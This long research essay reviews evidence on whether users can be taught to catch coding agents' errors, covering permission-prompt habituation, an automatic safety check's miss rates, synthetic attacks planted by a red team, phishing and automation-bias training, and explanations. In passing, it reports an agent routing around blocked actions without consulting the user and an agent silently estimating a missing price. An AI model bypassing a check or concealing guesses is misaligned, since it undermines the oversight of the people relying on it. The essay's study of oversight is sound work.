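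The kinds of commands players missed are a better guide to the lessons they would need than the overall rate is. Players let through 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that tried to access things outside the task, such as stored passwords for cloud services. The command they missed most, at 64.7%, was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed this just above the prompt. Advice to look out for frightening commands wouldn't have helped these players or the student, because a player had to connect the harmless name with the log line above it, just as the student had to connect `git restore .` with the morning's edits.

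### What the automatic check misses

How much a person can add also depends on the errors the check lets through. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to shared code) but hadn't mentioned a force push, which overwrites the shared history.

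Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic's fixes, the check missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. The improvement also held on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an earlier version of the check on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about the task's scope or risk. The check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't examine edits to files inside the project folder. Among the actions it did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones. This gives a *d′* of about zero, which means the check couldn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones on these requests. Ji and colleagues stress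 that their requests differ from normal use, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's.

A user has the best chance of adding something on requests like these, because the person who wrote "clean up the PR" knows what it was supposed to cover. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this advantage, since the planted command had replaced the agent's real proposal and the testers had no plans of their own for the project. The figure of 6 in 116 may therefore understate what a project's owner could contribute, though probably not what people contribute when they review commands at random.

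Anthropic drew a similar distinction in the earlier post, where it said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, at least in a paid test.

### Approvals in real use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weaker evidence of fatigue than the experiment. If one action in 100 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%, so vigilant and careless users would both have high approval rates. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Only the experiment shows that many of these approvals are reflexes.

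Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Some may have had good reason, for instance because the agent was working on a disposable copy. But any teaching that depends on permission prompts stops when the user turns them off.

The field comparison between manual approval and auto mode is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or higher, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3%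 with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity threshold Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. The comparison is still mildly reassuring about auto mode, since a large increase in harm would probably have shown up, but it can't show that human review increases harm.

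### Habituation

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, the brain forms a model of a warning at first sight and automatically compares later warnings with it. When they match, people rely on the model and look less closely at the screen. Permission prompts are well suited to producing this effect because the box looks the same every time and only the command inside it differs. In an online experiment cited in the paper, people clicked through a quick series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text then changed.

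Repeated warnings begin to lose people's attention almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people through a working week, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes for about half an hour a day as they rated the severity of 40 warnings. Participants' eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline during the sessions.

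People can look at warnings less and still decide well, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment on decisions. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. Four permissions were forbidden, including deleting the user's photos and selling their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on them first. Initially, the students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations, still refused 76%.

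This result counts against a teaching agent that would rely on explaining what is dangerous. The students had passed the quiz, and when the experiment ended they still rated the forbidden permissions 6 out of 7 for concern, compared with 2 for the permitted ones. Yet by then, those in the unchanging condition were installing nearly half of the forbidden apps. The students also had an easier job than the user of a coding agent, since they saw fewer than five warnings a day and more than a third of those were real.

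Inattention must have played a large part in the decline, because changing the warnings' design prevented about two thirds of it without changing the consequences of ignoring them. The drop was 11 percentage points instead of 32. Some of the decline may still have come from students learning that nothing happens to people who ignore the warnings.

An agent could easily vary the look of its prompts, which would get users to look again. That was all the students needed, because they already knew the rule, but a novice who looks again at `git restore .` still has to know what it does. The agent would have to explain the command as well as vary the prompt. The effect of novelty also probably fades. Vance and colleagues introduced new designs every four days to sustain it, and their three-week study was short compared with the time people spend using an agent.

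### Why some warnings keep working

Users still heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software. When the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity, they clicked through 70.2% of the warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt concluded that design can have an enormous effect on what users do and that security experts shouldn't dismiss users.

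But design can't explain the whole gap between the two browsers. Chrome didn't let users past the warning on some important sites, and those cases didn't count towards its rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to go ahead, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times would therefore ignore half of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Requiring more clicks didn't seem to help. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to get past, but of the users who made the first two, 84% also made the third.

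The warnings' reliability explains the differences at least as well as their appearance does. The warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites were nearly always right, and most people obeyed them in both browsers. The identity warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake by the website's operator. Chrome users also ignored the most common identity error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for an expired certificate, and they decided faster on the common error.

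Shlomo Breznitz described this *false alarm effect* in 1984, in which each false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people pay less attention to the next warning. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt tested one way to reduce it by randomly assigning Chrome users to six policies for how long the browser remembered a decision to ignore a warning before asking again. Across 1.6 million warnings, the share that people obeyed ranged from 56% to 70% by policy. Repeat visits may again explain some of this difference, since a browser that asks less often also records fewer refusals. But the experiment shows that a developer can change how often people heed a warning without changing its wording.

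When an agent asks permission for every action, almost all of its prompts are false alarms from the user's point of view. Each one suggests that the user might want to object, but there is hardly ever anything to object to.

People also ignore warnings for reasons other than habituation. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people just as they met real browser warnings. They obeyed or ignored the warnings for many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. The survey can't rule out habituation, because it is mostly unconscious and people may not be able to report it. Browser warnings are also much rarer than an agent's prompts, so it makes sense that repetition would matter less for them and that misunderstandings, which teaching can correct, would matter more.

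### Which confirmations could teach

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with. It describes the task in terms they can compare with what they wanted, and it arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way with a technical detail that is usually fine, and a user who refuses it has to think of an alternative.

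The 39% suggests that users form opinions about plans, which they must at least do if confirmations are to teach them anything. It doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because someone may reject a sound plan after having a better idea. People who ask for plans may also be more inclined to read them, and plans may have more wrong with them than single commands do. Plans do give users some feedback, because they can object and then compare the revised version with the original. It remains unclear whether this makes people better at judging plans, and it doesn't give them practice with the improvised commands that threatened the student's scripts.

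For those, an agent could build its lessons around the actions that the automatic check blocks. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approved 10,000 actions by hand would see 10 dangerous ones. If the check performed as it did in Anthropic's earlier figures, it would block about 8 of those and 40 safe ones. A user who reviewed only the blocked actions would answer about 48 prompts, one in six of them dangerous. That ratio is far better for keeping someone alert, and the safe cases would give practice in recognising false alarms.

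Such prompts would also be rare enough to explain properly. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. When blocked, Claude currently often finds another route without consulting the user, so a teaching agent would have to show the user what had happened. But users would practise only on errors that the check can already catch. To learn to spot the 116 that it missed, they would need other material, such as planted errors or past incidents.

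This would change the original proposal, because an agent that starts by asking about everything would use up a beginner's attention on routine commands during the sessions meant for teaching. It would do better to let the check handle those commands from the first day and save frequent questions for plans and consequential actions. The overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues found is also a reason to spread practice over several days.

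The main thing missing from the prompts in these studies was feedback. Neither Anthropic nor Vance and colleagues report telling people during the study whether they had answered correctly, so participants had little chance to learn from the repetition. The browser game did respond to mistakes, by freezing for a couple of seconds. Players caught more threats after the first few commands but missed more again towards the end of a game. The developer suspects that the early gain was just warming up and that time pressure may have caused the later decline.

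## Whether people can be taught to catch a system's errors

People can learn little from their approvals if nobody tells them which ones were mistakes. Some researchers have therefore exposed people to a system's failures during training, or shown them afterwards what they had missed. In experiments on control rooms, programming and email security, the results ranged from large improvements to almost none.

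### Meeting failures in training

People stop checking a machine partly because its reliability never seems to change. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers caught far more of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low than when it stayed constant. A trainer can put failures into the training without making the working agent less reliable.

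*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand, then practised with the aid on ten faults in a second session.

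The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure those students found out.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% (8 of 10) overlooked that fault, compared with 18% (2 of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms during training. Both groups were tiny. By the next missed alarm, three faults later, the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. The training let people experience their first failure when it did no harm, which matters if that failure would otherwise lose them a morning's work.

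The training made almost no difference with another kind of error. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the error had been checking 89% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, while those who missed it had been checking 49%. But a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had just viewed every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

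Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which trainees encountered wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. People seem to learn to distrust a particular function of a machine rather than the whole machine. Bahner and colleagues infer that training has to include failures of every main function.

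Teaching people about each type of error separately is feasible for an aid with two functions. But a coding agent can misread a request, destroy files, expose passwords or reach the right answer by a bad method, and a lesson about one of these errors may not help people much in catching the others. Exposure to errors also adds ongoing work. Students who had experienced missed alarms requested about a third more readings per minute while the system appeared healthy (19.1 against 14.4). The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether these students also became more likely to see faults that weren't there.

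Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field. They conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem it hasn't reported. Manzey also worked on the spacecraft experiments, and their results are compatible with the review if training reduces these errors without eliminating them. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and many people use an agent so that they can do something else while it works.

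### Showing programmers what they missed

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem with a coding agent. Their 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each used the agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass automated tests before they could hand it in, and they were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

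The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, visibly broken once and silently wrong once, in an order that varied between participants. Visibly broken code failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Silently wrong code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

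Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their three solutions had done, and in the next round they fixed 51.4%. The researchers traced how far each participant got.

| Silent defects for which the participant… | Round 1 (of 36) | Round 2 (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| checked anything beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
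| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone was already checking in round 1, so a reminder to check would have achieved little. Many of those checks could not have found the problem, because participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Of the 15 participants who produced evidence of the defect in round 1, four failed to recognise what it meant, compared with one of 20 in round 2. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable after allowing for the difficulty of the tasks, but those in the earlier steps could have been due to chance.

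This is encouraging for a teaching agent, because a single round of feedback came before a large improvement. But every participant had both the feedback and the practice, so the study can't show which helped. Some of the gain may have come from suspicion of the experiment. After learning of a failure in round 1, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people changed code that was already correct, so it is unclear whether participants got better at telling faulty code from correct code. A lower threshold for judging code faulty could even explain the better recognition, since someone who expects a trap is more likely to read an odd result as a defect.

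The defects also differed greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one fixed an error in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used `<=` instead of `<`. Gaube and colleagues note more generally that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Two equally good lessons could therefore appear to have very different effects if one covered the billing error and the other the timetable error.

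Feedback did little to improve people's sense of how well they were doing. Their average confidence on the silently wrong tasks went from 4.17 out of 5 to 4.09, a change that could easily be chance. Participants failed to fix 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect, at least when each person's ratings were compared with one another. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

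Catching a defect also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself.

### Whether one failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) that came directly after a visible failure, but 9.1% (1 of 11) when one correct task came in between. Their alertness seems to have disappeared after one success.

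The evidence for this is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the result suggestive. Only six people had the order with a correct task in between. Participants whose silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round fixed 39%, so if alertness had just worn off, the rate should have fallen to about that level, not 9%. Chance or the particular tasks probably exaggerated the drop, although the difference survived an adjustment for task difficulty. The published counts are also off by one. The paper gives an overall rate of 40%, or 14 of 35, for defects that came after a visible failure, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

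In the spacecraft experiment, a failure had a more lasting effect. After the first missed alarm, the aid handled two faults correctly, yet the students who had only been warned still caught most of the next missed alarms. This may be because they met the same kind of failure twice, while the programmers first met a failure that the tests caught and then one that the tests couldn't detect. Seeing the tests catch a failure may even lead people to believe, wrongly, that the tests will catch any problem.

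If so, an agent trying to teach its user to catch silent errors should have the user practise on them. Once the student with the broken script has learned to read error messages, they will still miss the mistake when a script runs without error but draws the wrong figure.

Participants who knew more Python also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes.

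### Introducing people to a system before they rely on it

Some lessons come earlier, when a person first uses a system. Carroll and Carrithers (1984), in *Training Wheels in a User Interface*, blocked the functions of a commercial word processor that most often got beginners into trouble. Choosing one only brought up a message that it was unavailable. Beginners with this version got started faster, did better work and spent less time on mistakes than those with the full program. An agent could apply the idea by working in a copy of the project at first, so that no command can do lasting damage. But these beginners were learning to avoid their own errors, and the word processor made no decisions for them to check.

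Cai and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, asked pathologists what they would want to know before working with an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. They wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to be cautious or lenient, much as they would with a new colleague. An agent could sensibly cover these points in its first session with a user, though the interviews couldn't show whether knowing them would help anyone catch a mistake.

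In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar and colleagues tested whether people can be taught when to rely on an AI system. They gave crowd workers, who had to answer questions with the system's help, examples chosen to show where it was reliable and where it wasn't. Performance improved among workers who drew the right lessons from the examples. Accurate teaching can still leave many people with the wrong rule for when to trust the system.

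In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues turned patterns in an AI system's errors into short written rules, which people practised applying, with feedback. The training made people more accurate at finding traffic lights in road images, but it didn't clearly help them answer multiple-choice questions with a language model. People can see when a rule such as "the system is unreliable on dark images" applies, but when a language model answers questions on many subjects, its weak spots may have no visible sign. Shell commands are probably in between, since some dangerous commands share a recognisable form, while the danger of `git restore .` depends on what else is in the folder.

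### Lessons at the moment of a mistake

For almost 20 years, companies have used a training method similar to a teaching agent's planted errors. In *embedded phishing training*, an employer sends its staff imitations of the emails criminals use to steal passwords or install malicious software. Anyone who clicks on the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The test comes during ordinary work, the error is harmless and the feedback is immediate.

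Early studies of phishing training had good results. *Protecting People from Phishing* (Kumaraguru et al., 2007) found in laboratory experiments that embedded lessons worked better than the security notices companies usually sent out. In *School of Phish*, the same team's field study of 515 people, trained users retained what they had learned after 28 days.

The team also looked at false alarms. Kumaraguru (2009) reports in *PhishGuru*, a doctoral thesis named after the training system, that its embedded lessons didn't make people less willing to click on links in legitimate messages. By contrast, in a study summarised in a presentation by Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory, people who read training materials on the web became better at recognising phishing sites but also had more false positives. Only the embedded lessons appeared to teach people to suspect phishing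 without also making them more suspicious of legitimate messages or sites.

A much larger trial has since cast doubt on how well such lessons work in practice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, those who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, those who clicked received a lesson, either as a page to read or as an exercise with questions. The lesson gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

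Training lowered the odds of clicking on a fake email by 9.5%, and the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven fake emails clicked on the eighth.

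### Why the hospital trial found so little

The main reason is probably that few people took the lesson. In 37% to 51% of training sessions, depending on the type of lesson, the employee closed the page immediately. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Volunteers in laboratory studies had often spent several minutes on such material, and 15 minutes in one study. Ho and colleagues think the difference probably arises because people treat security as secondary to whatever they were trying to do. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain it, because employees completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones.

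Embedded training also has limited reach because only people who click see a lesson. Of the roughly 15,800 people in the four trained groups, 9,049 saw a lesson at some point, so over 40% never did. If a third of all members had seen one by a typical month, an average improvement of 1.7 points across everybody would mean about 5 points among those who had. That is a better result for the lessons, but still small compared with the difference between an easy email and a tempting one.

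The earlier field studies may also have overestimated the effect of training. Some had no untrained control group and measured whether failure rates fell over time. Because some emails fool 2% of people and others fool as many as 31%, a company can produce a falling failure rate just by sending less convincing emails later.

For a teaching agent, the most interesting comparison is between types of lesson. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received interactive lessons but hadn't completed one. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Careful people may be more likely to finish a lesson, which could explain the lower odds. Ho and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because careful people should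 then also have done better after finishing a static page. Their argument isn't decisive, because answering every question in an interactive lesson takes more patience than scrolling to a button on a static page, and so may select a more careful group. Employees completed 15.6% of the general interactive lessons and 32.6% of the general static ones.

Other trials in real workplaces had similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people given embedded training failed more often than those given none. In a later, smaller study, Lain and colleagues found a modest benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. Much of the benefit of embedded training may therefore come from the reminder that phishing exists. Rozema and Davis (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Anti-Phishing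 Training Does Not Work*.

Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) compared several other defences in a study of hospital staff and found that technical detection, including spam filters and warnings inside suspicious emails, worked best. Labelling every external email had no effect or an inconsistent one. This is similar to the argument for checking agents automatically and prompting users only about actions already flagged. Some employees also reacted to the fake emails with fear, shame, guilt or hostility. An agent that plants errors to teach its users would risk the same reactions unless they had agreed to it, as the proposal requires.

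An agent would have some advantages over a page that teaches people about phishing. It could hold a risky command until the user answered a question about it, so the user couldn't just close the lesson and carry on. It could fit the lesson into one sentence, which someone with only ten seconds might read. It could also give feedback to people who answered correctly. But forcing people through a lesson doesn't ensure that they learn from it. In the hospital trial, employees who spent more time on the lessons were no less likely to click on phishing links.

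### How large, lasting and general the effects are

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rough sense of how much difference these effects would make. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check had let through. Between the two rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' odds of fixing a silent defect rose by a factor of about 2.75. If a lesson raised the testers' odds of refusing by as much, they would stop about 15 of the 116, and the share of all dangerous commands stopped by either the check or the testers would rise from 89.6% to 90.4%. If the lesson instead cut their odds of missing a command by 9.5%, as in the hospital trial, they would stop between 6 and 7 of the 116.

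The tasks are too different for these figures to be forecasts, but the same improvement helps someone who already catches a quarter of the errors far more than someone who catches one in twenty. Lessons may therefore help mainly with plans and other decisions that users already read with some care.

Little is known about how long the benefit to an overseer lasts. The spacecraft students practised with the aid and took their test in the same session, and the programmers did both their rounds in one sitting. Phishing studies have followed people for longer. In *School of Phish*, trained users still did better after 28 days. But Ho and colleagues cite other studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after one month. At the medical centre, employees who had completed the compulsory annual security course within the past month clicked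 on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it over a year before.

An agent could repeat its lessons more often than an annual course can, and when the user needs them. But repetition only helps if people learned something useful from the earlier lessons, and they learned little from eight months of fake emails.

It is harder to teach people to catch kinds of error that their training didn't cover. Training with missed alarms did not help the spacecraft students catch wrong diagnoses. In the hospital trial, the trained groups clicked about a third as often as the control group on a message about a compromised login, the sort of email that phishing courses warn about. But on the vacation policy message, 31.0% of the control group failed, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups.

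The programmers' second round is the best evidence that people can apply a lesson to an error they haven't seen, because each silent defect was new to them. But the errors were of the same general type, in short Python functions with a written list of requirements. The programmers may have carried over a habit of checking, requirement by requirement, what the tests had left out. An agent could teach that habit in a sentence and let the user practise it on every plan. Applying it to code still requires knowing the language well enough to devise a test and interpret the result, which a few prompts won't teach.

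## Whether an agent's explanations help users judge it

Beginners lack the knowledge to devise a test for an agent's work, and an agent could try to supply some of it by explaining what it does. An explanation can help the user with the decision at hand, teach something the user will apply later without help, or just make the user more willing to agree. A user who feels well informed can't easily tell which of these has happened. Researchers have mostly studied immediate decisions and agreement, by counting how often people accept right and wrong advice, and have seldom tested later what people learned.

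### More agreement without better judgment

Several studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people judged 51% of reviews correctly on their own and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone got 87% right. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their score, even if they ignore the explanation's content.

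Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

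The explanations didn't improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. People became more reluctant to object to the AI's answers and stayed about as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with highlights chosen by a person, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation.

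The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and the software told participants after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, the feedback contributed at least as much to the improvement as the explanations did.

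### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a choice that people make by weighing effort against benefits. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort but lets its mistakes through, while checking the answer or doing the task alone takes work. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, and in many earlier experiments the explanations didn't make it much easier. For instance, to check an explanation of a reading comprehension answer, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

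In its simplest form, the account predicts that a person will check when

*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is the loss that a check would prevent, and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose one action in 1,000 would destroy a morning's work, or four hours, and that a check would always catch it. Checking then saves 14.4 seconds per action on average. A user who would need five minutes to look up each command is right not to bother, while one who could check in five seconds should do it every time.

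Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which were hard to solve alone. Accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because it was tedious to follow. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

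These results are encouraging for a particular kind of explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation contained visible proof of the mistake, and the participants had already practised with feedback. Agents' explanations rarely contain such proof. When the agent proposed `git restore .` to the student with the broken script, it gave a clean state as the reason. That was consistent with everything on the screen, so rereading the explanation would not have revealed a problem.

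### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations, a designer can try to make them. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think, for example with a checklist or an enforced pause. Doctors have used such methods to reduce errors in diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with an AI that gave nutrition advice. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

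The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table gives the share of people who chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

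Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so forcing must have lowered accuracy in other cases. The three versions of forcing didn't differ reliably. This slightly weakens the case for a teaching agent that asks for the user's judgment before giving its own, since a plain delay may work about as well.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They base this on a correlation: the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. In a direct comparison of the groups, people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower for preference (3.62 out of 5 against 3.78) and trust (3.72 against 3.91), and both differences could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs more complex. The sessions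 lasted only about 15 minutes, so the ratings may also understate how annoying a 30-second wait becomes with repeated use.

Forcing users to think seemed to help some more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An agent that makes its users think might therefore help least the people who most need prompting to do so.

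Nobody tested these participants later without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether forcing taught them anything about food. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active work. If agents' users are similar, a developer who asks them whether an explanation helped will get a misleading answer.

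### What users do with an agent's record

An agent's explanation of a finished task is often an *action trace*, a record of its steps with summaries and sometimes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web for its user and can ask for approval as it works.

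In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent hadn't found the youth price and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

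The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a *specification*, which listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed sensible, as in "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right sort of website, but not whether it misread the page.

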